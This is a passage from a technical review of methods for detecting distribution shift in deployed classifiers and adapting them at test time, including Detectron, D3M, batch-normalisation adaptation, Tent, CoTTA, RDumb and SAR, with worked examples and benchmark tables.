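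1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the source training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the target batch. For a batch of n images, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so contradicting the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.
2. Set aside the target images on which the two disagree, and train another new classifier on the rest. Stop after five classifiers at most.
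3. Calculate the share of the batch on which any new classifier disagreed.
4. Compare this with the shares from 100 batches of unused source images that went through the same steps. Raise an alarm if it is higher than 95% of them.

For example, if 95% of familiar batches of 20 images produce six disagreements or fewer, a new batch with 11 raises an alarm. A second version averages the deployed and new classifiers' probabilities and compares the entropy of these averages between source and target images.

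Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to lower accuracy. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of images resembling CIFAR-10, tumour slides from a new hospital, and heart-disease records from other countries and hospitals. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Tumour slides (10 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 50) |
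|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

The ordinary ensemble also consists of several classifiers, but they are not trained to disagree. It scored 14% on ten tumour slides, compared with 97% for Detectron, which suggests that training the classifiers to disagree accounts for most of the gain.

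These results show that Detectron is sensitive, but not that it ignores harmless shifts. All three shifts were harmful, and the researchers set the false-alarm rate on source data with no shift. A test that detected every change would have scored just as well. The CIFAR-10 results give some indirect evidence that disagreement is related to error. Accuracy on the remaining images rose after each round, so the classifiers tended to disagree first on images that the deployed classifier got wrong.

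Detectron also needs the labelled training data after release, which privacy rules may forbid, and it has to train new classifiers for every batch. A few rounds of training are enough when a deployed network already exists. After too many rounds, the new classifiers also learn to disagree on familiar images, so their disagreement no longer indicates drift.

### A flaw in the training objective

A network cannot learn directly from a count of disagreements, because the count does not change smoothly with the weights. Detectron therefore minimises a substitute loss on the target images. If the deployed classifier chose class y out of K classes, and p_c is the new classifier's probability for class c, the loss is

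−(1/(K − 1)) · Σ log p_c, summed over every class except y

This loss is low only if the new classifier spreads its probability over all the other classes, even though choosing any one of them would count as disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, minimising this loss together with the usual training loss can fail to maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data. A second common loss has the same flaw.

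Suppose there are five classes, and for some type of image the combined loss gives agreement on source data half as much weight as disagreement on target data. Disagreeing is then the better choice, but the loss is lowest when the new classifier assigns a probability of 1/3 to the deployed classifier's answer and 1/6 to each of the other four classes. The deployed classifier's answer is still the most probable, so Detectron records no disagreement.

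Marchant and colleagues replace the loss with −log(1 − p_y), which lets the remaining 2/3 go to a single class. They give a proof that the new loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it maximises disagreement. However, the loss depends only on p_y, so spreading the 2/3 evenly, at 1/6 per class, gives the same loss. The guarantee therefore seems to need a stricter definition of agreement than choosing the most probable class.

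The change improved detection on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. Detectron's AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. This test used only one dataset, and the models were decision trees rather than neural networks. The losses are equivalent when there are two classes, so the flaw does not affect the earlier results on tumour slides.

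### Sampling answers instead of training classifiers

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes a cheaper method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). The deployed network has a special last layer that turns the representation of each image into a probability distribution over logits instead of a single set. The average prediction is the network's answer. The monitor then works as follows:

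1. For a batch of held-out source images, draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from these distributions.
2. Calculate how often each set differs from the network's own answers, and keep the highest rate.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn the normal range.
4. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is above a chosen percentile of that range.

D3M needs no training after release and no stored training data. But it samples the alternative answers separately for each image, so they do not come from a single alternative classifier. At a sampling temperature of 1, which was used for three of the four datasets, the chance that a sampled answer differs from the network's own is exactly one minus the network's confidence. If the confidence is 0.9 on every image, the expected disagreement is 10%. D3M is therefore close to a monitor of average confidence, and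 it should also fail on new images that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

With 10 cases per batch, D3M detected 40% of the shifted batches on CIFAR-10.1, 89% on tumour slides and 38% on heart disease. With 50 cases, it detected 74%, 99% and 69%, and with 200 it detected at least 99% on all three datasets. These rates are not directly comparable with Detectron's, because D3M ran at a 10% false-alarm level and the results include only training runs that stayed below that level on source data. The researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifted data, which a hospital cannot do before the shift occurs.

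The more relevant test used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model predicted death within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed in later six-month periods. D3M raised few alarms over this time, while the other methods raised more. In a second test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients over 85, which clearly lowered its performance. All the methods detected this shift. This is direct evidence that a monitor can raise few alarms during a harmless shift and still detect a harmful one. The harmful shift was extreme, though, with a death rate of 7.8% among the oldest patients and 0.8% among the youngest. A harder test would pair a large harmless shift with a small harmful one.

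The paper's proof that disagreement implies lost accuracy does not fill this gap. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε) between source and target data, where ε is an error tolerance and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event). Disagreement between two fixed classifiers is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. For example, with κ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the condition requires a rise of 0.7, but the largest possible rise is 0.3. The converse does hold. If the labelling rule is unchanged and the set of possible classifiers includes it, a harmful shift always allows some accurate classifier to disagree more.

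### Predicting the model's mistakes

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. This is easier when the mistakes are concentrated in recognisable groups. Amoukou and colleagues trained such error estimators on labelled source data. Most predicted the exact error poorly, explaining only 10% to 26% of its variance in the main tabular experiments.

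The researchers therefore used the estimates only to separate large errors from small ones. Using further labelled data, they set one threshold for the true error and one for the estimated error. They chose the pair that caught the most large errors while keeping inputs with small errors to at most 20% of those flagged.

Suppose the estimator flags 10% of source inputs, made up of 8.5% with large errors and 1.5% with small errors, which are flagged by mistake. After release, it flags 18% of inputs. If mistaken flags still make up at most 1.5% of inputs, at least 16.5% have large errors, almost double the earlier 8.5%. A new scanner that made easy images resemble hard ones would push mistaken flags above 1.5% and cause a false alarm.

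Amoukou and colleagues fed the flagged share into an alarm that runs continuously. It detected 83% of the harmful simulated shifts, and 11% of its alerts were false. When the alarm used the average estimated error instead, it detected 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false. In a test on US census data, models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and years. The alarm detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, but 1.9% of its alerts were false.

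The method also worked on images. A network trained on photographs of celebrities did badly on blond men, and the alarm went off soon after the researchers increased the share of blond men in the stream. The estimator had probably seen blond men among its labelled examples, so the test shows that the method can detect an increase in inputs the network was already known to handle badly. A weakness that appears only after release would be harder to detect.

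### Recreating the shift on labelled data

The error estimator takes the raw input, so it does not depend on what information the deployed network's hidden layers have kept. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the inputs. It reproduces the observed change on old labelled data and measures the model's performance there. For example, if customer income is suddenly missing from 20% of records, an engineer could delete it from 20% of the old records and see how many more predictions are wrong.

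It matters whether the gaps come from a software fault or from new customers who have no recorded income. In experiments with simulated faults, separating changes in the population from faults in the data generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. Making this distinction gives the engineer more guidance than a drop in confidence does, but changes are probably much easier to describe and reproduce in a table of customer records than in X-rays.

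### What each method uses and assumes

None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, and each also depends on a further assumption.

| Method | Taken from the deployed model | Trained separately | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | Output probabilities | Nothing; one threshold is fitted | The source threshold still gives the right error rate |
| Detectron | Predicted classes, and often its weights as a starting point | New classifiers for every batch | The deployed model is often wrong where equally good models can disagree |
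| D3M | Representation and distribution over logits | Nothing after release | Sampled answers vary more when accuracy falls |
| Learned error estimator | Its errors on labelled source data | A second model, before release | The share of mistaken flags does not rise |
| Recreated shift | Its predictions on altered source data | No second predictor is needed | The recreated change matches the real one |

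## Experiments on correcting a network from its activation statistics

If a monitor suggests that accuracy has fallen, an engineer can partly correct for the shift using the same normalisation statistics that reveal it.

### Why stored statistics go wrong

Batch normalisation rescales each feature separately. It subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

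x̄ = (x − μ)/σ
output = γx̄ + β

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images, so the later layers learn to work with a normalised feature x̄ that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network also stores averages of μ and σ and uses them after release.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in training, and a new scanner changes these to 2 and 4. An ordinary image from the new scanner has a value of 2, and normalizing with the stored training statistics leaves it at 2, so the later layers respond as if the feature were unusually strong.

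Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, proposed that common image corruptions mostly appear inside a network as changes of this kind. Their correction mixes the stored statistics with those of the new images:

new mean = (N × source mean + n × target mean) / (N + n)

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N is the number of images that the stored statistics count for. With N = n = 16, the new scanner's feature gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.5. The ordinary value of 2 then becomes (2 − 1)/√2.5 = 0.63, which is much closer to the expected 0. Setting N to 0 uses only the new images, and a very large N leaves the network unchanged.

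### The 2020 results on corrupted photographs

Schneider and colleagues tested the correction on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to ImageNet's validation photographs. The benchmark's corruption error is a network's error as a percentage of that of AlexNet, a much older network. The table gives their results when the correction entirely replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from a large number of new images.

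| Network | Corruption error, stored statistics | Corruption error, new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger ResNeXt-101 with the same pre-training | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% without any labels or training. But it barely helped the smaller network with extensive pre-training, and it made the larger one slightly worse. Pre-training on so many images had probably already made their features less sensitive to corruption.

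Even one image can help, because batch normalisation averages each feature over all positions in the image. A single image lowered ResNet-50's corruption error to 71.4 with N = 16, but raised it to 117.8 with N = 1, because the image's noisy statistics then received half of the weight.

The correction also needs images that have all shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and strengths together, the correction reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, presumably because the average over many corruptions fits none of them well. It did not help on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs, or on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, where the error stayed above 99%. Rescaling cannot help if the network relies on the wrong features.

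### Predicting the error from the same statistics

Schneider and colleagues also measured how far the statistics had moved, using the Wasserstein distance. If each feature follows a normal distribution, the squared distance for one feature is

W² = (μ_s − μ_t)² + (σ_s − σ_t)²

where s stands for source and t for target. For the new scanner, W² is 2² + 1² = 5, so W is about 2.2. The researchers divided by the source variance, so that features with large values would not dominate, and averaged the result over the network's layers.

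They then tried to predict ResNet-50's error on corrupted images. For each of four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital), they took one corruption and fitted a straight line to the network's error at five strengths. They report that the line is accurate to within 1 to 2 percentage points for the corruption it was fitted to, but only to within 5 to 15 points for other corruptions in the same category. The 1 to 2 point figure measures how well a line fits its own five points, so it isn't really a test of prediction. It is also somewhat too low, because in their detailed results the average gap is 3.2 points for blur and 5.5 for weather.

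On other corruptions, the lines underestimated the average error in all four categories. For blur, the predicted error was 54.5% and the true error was 64.9%. The lines also differ between categories. At a distance of 1.5, the predicted error is 39% for noise and 62% for digital corruptions, so an engineer would have to know the type of corruption to interpret the distance.

The distance is therefore better for detecting drift than for estimating accuracy. The thresholded confidence method of Garg and colleagues had an average gap of 4.9 points on corrupted ImageNet photographs, without needing labelled examples of any corruption. The experiments differed in their details, but their results give no reason to prefer the distance for estimating accuracy.

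### Tent: making the network more confident

New means and variances leave the learned scale γ and shift β as they were. Tent, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjusts these as well. They make up less than 1% of the network's weights. For each batch of B images, it does the following:

1. Normalise every feature with the batch's own mean and variance.
2. Predict the probability p_i(c) of each class c for each image i.
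3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions: L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p_i(c) log p_i(c).
4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers L: γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β, where η is the step size.

Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often, and its parameter updates apply from the next batch onwards. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with new means and variances alone and 44.0% with Tent. On the strongest corruptions of CIFAR-10, the new statistics accounted for most of the gain, reducing the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it further to 14.3%.

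The entropy loss contains no labels, so minimizing it reinforces wrong answers as readily as right ones. For two classes, let s be the logit for pneumonia minus the logit for a clear X-ray, and let p be the predicted probability of pneumonia. The derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s·p(1 − p), so lowering the entropy always moves s further from zero without changing its sign.

Suppose s = γx̄ + β, with γ = 1 and β = 0. An X-ray showing no pneumonia has x̄ = 3, perhaps because of an artefact from the new scanner, and the network gives it a 95% probability of pneumonia. The entropy is 0.19, and its derivatives are −0.41 for γ and −0.14 for β. If we ignore the other images in the batch and take a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice, γ becomes 1.41 and β becomes 0.14. Tent's update has reduced the entropy to 0.07, as intended, but has raised the probability of pneumonia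 for the same X-ray to 99%.

The update also raises the predicted probability of pneumonia for another patient's clear X-ray, with x̄ = −0.05, from 49% to 52%, so the network now gets both X-rays wrong. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how such errors can build up over a long stream of inputs until the model collapses.

EATA skips images with high entropy because adapting on them can hurt performance, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). A common threshold is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 0.28 for two classes. The first X-ray's entropy was 0.19, so this filter would not exclude it.

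When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the network's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1. Detectron easily detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1, so a monitor can reveal a loss of accuracy that Tent cannot repair.

Entropy seems more useful for estimating a network's accuracy than as a quantity to minimize. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, found a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across batches. When Wang and colleagues lowered the entropy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the change in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the true loss. The gap between these correlations is large, though the two studies used different networks and data.

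### Aligning source and target features

Another approach is to train the network until its features have the same distribution on old and new data. This usually requires the original training data, which a hospital that bought the network may not have.

Adversarial alignment adds a domain classifier that is trained to predict from the network's features whether an image is from the source data or the new data. The network is trained to classify the labelled source images correctly while also making the domain classifier fail. The training procedure reverses the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before passing it back to the network, so the features change in the direction that makes the domain classifier less accurate.

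Covariance matching needs no second classifier. It calculates the covariance matrix of the features on each dataset and adds the squared differences between corresponding entries of these matrices to the training loss. Batch-normalisation adaptation is a simpler, related method that matches only the mean and variance of each feature and needs no training.

Wang and colleagues compared adversarial alignment with the methods that need less computation, and the table gives the error rates. The last two columns are for a network trained on digits in photographs of house numbers and then tested on handwritten digits, either plain (MNIST) or in a harder variant (MNIST-M).

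| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | MNIST | MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| New means and variances | 17.3% | 42.6% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial alignment | 18.3% | 38.9% | 15.0% | 33.4% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% | 10.0% | 37.0% |

Adversarial alignment was clearly better than Tent only on MNIST-M, and on the digits it took about 80 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues also plotted features from noisy CIFAR-100 images. New means and variances moved these features back towards those of clean images. Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a network that had adapted using the true labels. So making new features resemble the old ones is not always the best way to recover accuracy.

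### Why alignment can fail when class frequencies change

Alignment can do harm when the mix of patients changes, as in the winter epidemic. Suppose a feature averages 1 for pneumonia and −1 for clear X-rays, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the network predicts pneumonia when the normalised feature is above 0. The classes are balanced in training, so the overall mean is 0 and the network misclassifies 2.3% of each class.

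Then pneumonia falls to 20% of cases, but the X-rays in each class look the same as before. If the network keeps using the stored statistics, its error stays at 2.3%. But the mean of the new data is −0.6, so subtracting that mean instead moves the dividing line from 0 to −0.6. The network then classifies 21% of the clear X-rays as pneumonia, and its overall error rises to 17%.

Matching the variances also distorts the feature. The overall variance includes the spread between the classes, so it falls from 1.25 to 0.89 just because one class has become rarer. An adversarial method has the same problem, because the domain classifier can distinguish old data from new by the share of pneumonia cases alone. The network can make the two completely indistinguishable only by making some clear X-rays look like pneumonia.

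An engineer could first estimate the new class frequencies with the confusion matrix, but the estimate is reliable only if the images within each class have stayed the same. Engineers considering alignment usually suspect that the images have changed.

SHOT's large failure in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) may have a similar cause. SHOT lowers the entropy of each prediction but also rewards the network for using many different classes. It raised the score on tumour slides from 62.3% to 80.3%, but lowered the score on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, from 55.4% to 13.9%. Tent left both scores almost unchanged. The tumour dataset is evenly balanced, while toxic comments are a small minority in CivilComments, so pushing predictions towards an even split would help on the tumour slides and hurt on the comments. However, the comparison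 does not isolate this cause.

### Small and class-skewed batches

The same problem can occur without a lasting change in class frequencies, because a single batch may contain an unusual mix of classes. If every patient in a batch has a clear X-ray, the batch mean in the example is −1, and the network classifies half of the patients as having pneumonia. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the test data so that the statistics average over the classes. Shuffling is easy on a benchmark but often impossible in a live stream, such as camera video, where consecutive frames show the same objects.

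Larger batches reduce random variation in the class mix and give more accurate statistics. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* measured the effect on six corruptions of CIFAR-10, where the unadapted network was 68.5% accurate. New statistics raised this to 82.3% with batches of 32, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. Tent reached 83.8%, 85.1% and 84.8% with the same batch sizes. Its accuracy may have fallen slightly at 512 because Tent makes one update per batch, so larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images.

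A large batch does not help if its images come from only a few classes. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs et al., 2025) tested this with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. The methods tested classify a whole batch jointly, for example by fitting a normal distribution to the features of each class. The table gives the average accuracy on 11 datasets.

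| Method | Batches of 64 with 1 to 4 classes | Whole dataset at once |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| ZLaP | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| TransCLIP | 38.9% | 70.3% |
| EM-Dirichlet | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| StatA | 70.4% | 69.9% |

TransCLIP looks like the best method on the whole datasets, but it loses 26 points when each batch contains only a few classes. EM-Dirichlet penalises the use of many classes, so it does worse when batches contain many. An operator who doesn't know the class mix in advance could lose far more with any of the first three methods than they could gain.

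StatA, which Zanella and colleagues developed, avoids both failures with a formula much like the one for mixing batch-normalisation statistics. If the method currently assigns n images to a class, the estimated centre of that class is

(1 × text representation + n × average of the images) / (n + 1)

A class with three images gets three quarters of its centre from those images, and the centre of a class with none stays at its text description. Because the text anchors each class separately, a batch without dogs does not change the model's representation of dogs. With a single mean for the whole batch, it could.

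### Models without batch normalisation

Many recent networks, including the transformer version of CLIP in these tests, use layer normalisation. It calculates a mean and variance across the features of each input, independently of the rest of the batch. It therefore has no stored statistics that could go out of date or be replaced, but an engineer can still adjust the learned scale and shift.

Changing the type of normalisation does not remove the effect of drift. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which also works on one image at a time. Its corruption error was 72.4, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network and 62.2 after adaptation. On the shuffled corruptions, where adaptation hardly helped, group normalisation had the lower error, at 57.3% compared with 60.9%. It may therefore be the better choice when every image comes from a different camera.

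Tent does little to improve CLIP's accuracy. When Zanella and colleagues applied it to batches of 128 images from a stream in which the classes of successive images were weakly correlated, average accuracy rose from 65.2% to 65.8%. They suggest that the lack of batch normalisation may explain the small gain. When the classes arrived one after another, average accuracy fell to 64.5%, and accuracy on satellite images fell from 48.3% to 37.0%.

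Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 adaptation methods on CLIP in a shared codebase. The natural shifts in the table include sketches, artworks and newly collected photographs.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 26.9% |
| SAR | Normalisation layers | 57.5% | 31.6% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9% | 35.0% |
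| TPS | Text representation of each class | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| R-TPT | Text prompt | 59.6% | 4.5% |

SAR and DeYO lower entropy as Tent does, but use more selective evidence. SAR filters out unreliable images and, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, looks for weights in a flat region of the entropy loss. DeYO also uses evidence from patches of the image. Their results show that adjusting the scale and shift in normalisation layers can still correct for corruption without stored statistics. Adjusting these layers barely helped with sketches and artworks, where adjusting the text representation worked much better. Noise and blur change the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control, but a sketch of a dog differs from a photograph in more abstract ways.

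Choosing a method from its results on one kind of shift is risky. R-TPT improved accuracy by 2.4 points on natural shifts but reduced it to less than a fifth of the original level on corruptions.

### When adaptation hurts

Adaptation can reduce accuracy when the shift is mild, even if the type of shift suits the method. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested a network on all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. On average, new statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent by 13.3. The gain was 26 points or more for noise but about 5 for weather effects.

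Accuracy fell in 7 of the 75 conditions with new statistics and in 6 with Tent. These conditions were weak changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. With the slightest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with new statistics and by 1.1 with Tent.

Benchmark averages give every condition the same weight, but a real camera may operate in normal conditions most of the time. Suppose adaptation lowers accuracy by one point in normal conditions and raises it by 20 points under heavy corruption. If 5% of images are heavily corrupted and the rest are normal, the average gain is only 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 points.

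The study also found that EATA performed almost the same as new statistics alone, differing by an average of 0.09 points. This may result from the study's settings rather than from EATA itself. To avoid redundant updates, the study's version of EATA skipped any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the average of earlier predictions. With ten balanced classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 with that average, so the filter probably rejected nearly every image after the first batch.

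Adaptation also takes time, which most benchmarks ignore. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on ImageNet-C with hard deadlines, penalties for delay or a limit on extra computation. Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on most corruptions, but at least one other method beat it in 211 of 240 timed tests.

The arithmetic for hard deadlines is simple. If new batches keep arriving while the system is busy and it has to skip them, then

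useful accuracy = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches

A method that can process only half of the batches must double the network's accuracy on them to match the uncorrected network overall. This is possible for a network whose accuracy has fallen to 18%, as ResNet-50's does on severe corruptions, but impossible for one still above 50%. Sreeram and colleagues conclude that a practical method should use more computation on difficult shifts and less on easy ones.

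## Experiments on when to adapt, reset or retrain

Tent's changes to the learned scale and shift carry over from one batch to the next, so its errors can build up over a long stream. An operator therefore has to decide when to keep adapting, return to the original weights, or retrain.

### How errors accumulate

Even a network that classifies everything correctly can collapse. As before, let s be the logit for pneumonia minus the logit for a clear X-ray, with s = x̄ + β, where x̄ is 1 for a pneumonia image and −1 for a clear one. Suppose earlier updates have moved β from 0 to 0.5. The two images then have s = 1.5 and s = −0.5, so both predictions are still right.

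Lowering the entropy pushes each s away from zero with a strength of |s|·p(1 − p). This is 0.22 for the pneumonia image and 0.12 for the clear one, so β rises. The rise moves the clear image's s closer to zero, which weakens its push further. With the same two images at every update and a step size of 1, the network classifies the clear X-ray as pneumonia after the seventh update. Both images then push β in the same direction, and nothing in the entropy loss reverses this.

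*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-100 by presenting 15 kinds of corruption one after another without resetting the network in between. On the first corruption, Tent's error was 37.2%, compared with 42.1% for new normalisation statistics alone. By the fourth, Tent's error was the higher of the two, and on the last it was 90.4%, compared with 41.2%.

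Collapse depends on the stream and its length. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no collapse of Tent or EATA in its long-stream test. This is weak evidence about EATA, because the study's version apparently hardly adapted.

Anyone who supplies the unlabelled inputs can also influence the adapted weights. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that a small share of malicious inputs caused large drops in performance.

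### CoTTA: averaging and random restoration

Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed a method called CoTTA, which makes the network's self-generated labels more reliable and keeps its weights near their original values. It works with two copies of the network, a student that learns from each batch and a teacher that changes slowly:

1. The teacher predicts the class probabilities. If the original network's confidence in an image is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered versions of that image.
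2. The student updates all its weights to match the teacher's predictions.
3. The teacher's weights θ′ move a small way towards the student's weights θ: θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its original value with a probability of 1%, so a weight goes about 100 updates between restorations on average.

On a sequence of CIFAR-10 corruptions, Tent had an average error of 20.7%. Learning from a slow teacher lowered this to 18.3%, adding averaging over altered images lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration lowered it to 16.2%. On the last corruption of the CIFAR-100 sequence, CoTTA, which combines all three, had an error of 33.5%, lower than updating only the normalization statistics and far lower than Tent.

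### A benchmark long enough to expose collapse

Results were less favourable on longer streams. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test, which joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end.

Every CCC image has two corruptions, and over a run one gradually weakens while the other strengthens, as when fog turns to rain. To keep the difficulty constant, the researchers measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and strengths. They then chose sequences of these combinations that kept this accuracy near 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard). Each difficulty level has nine runs, one for each pairing of three speeds of change with three corruption orders.

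Press and colleagues count a network as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network, even if it still predicts many classes. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without the penalty on forgetting.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
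| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA was the second-best method on the shorter test but nearly useless on CCC-Medium, although the two tests are about equally difficult for an unadapted network. Of the nine adaptation methods tested, only new statistics, EATA and RDumb beat the unadapted network at all three levels. New statistics involve no learning and so cannot accumulate errors, which makes them a safe choice for an operator who cannot watch for collapse.

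### RDumb: a reset every 1,000 steps

RDumb adapts with ETA's loss and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. On the corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 batches, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Resetting works because it prevents this long decline and causes only a short period of poor predictions.

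In the tuning experiment, accuracy changed little when the reset interval was between 500 and 2,000 steps. It was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, but only 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps.

This simple rule matched or beat the earlier methods in nearly all of the main comparisons, but its lead over EATA on ResNet-50 was small. The lead was much larger on a vision transformer, where RDumb scored 50.2% on CCC-Medium, the unadapted network 42.0% and EATA 38.5%. On CCC-Hard, EATA beat RDumb on four of nine networks. RDumb also scored below one of the unadapted networks, at 8.0% against 9.3%, so scheduled resets do not guarantee that adaptation helps.

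*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises resetting at fixed intervals because accuracy drops sharply just after each reset and one interval is unlikely to suit every case. A monitor could address both problems if some internal signal changed before accuracy collapsed. The size of the weights is one candidate, since entropy minimisation makes them grow, but when Press and colleagues ran RDumb without resets, the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

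### SAR: a reset when confidence is suspiciously high

Entropy is a more useful signal for deciding when to reset. Niu, Wu and colleagues observed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) that a collapsed network's predictions have very low entropy. Their method, SAR, keeps a running average of the entropy loss and resets the adapted weights to their original values when this average falls below a small threshold.

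SAR uses its reset as a last resort. Niu and colleagues tested it on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs that arrived sorted by class. On a vision transformer, adding the reset to the rest of the method raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%. The whole gain came from two of the 15 corruptions, snow (19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (22.1% to 48.3%). On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, the reset did not change average accuracy.

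The follow-up *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports a smaller gain when images arrive one at a time, from 55.7% to 56.4%. The reset therefore serves more to protect against failure than to improve performance in general.

Low entropy is also ambiguous, because a network that classifies easy images correctly has low entropy too. A threshold low enough to avoid false alarms may detect collapse late or not at all. When Lim and colleagues tested SAR, it scored 22.3% on CCC-Medium and 2.0% on CCC-Hard, slightly above the unadapted network but far below RDumb.

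### Adaptive and Selective Reset

Lim and colleagues look instead at whether the predictions concentrate on a few classes. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the logits over a batch, converts the average into probabilities p̂ with the softmax function, and calculates

C_t = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

This is the negative of the entropy of p̂. It is close to zero when one class dominates the batch and more negative when the predictions are varied.

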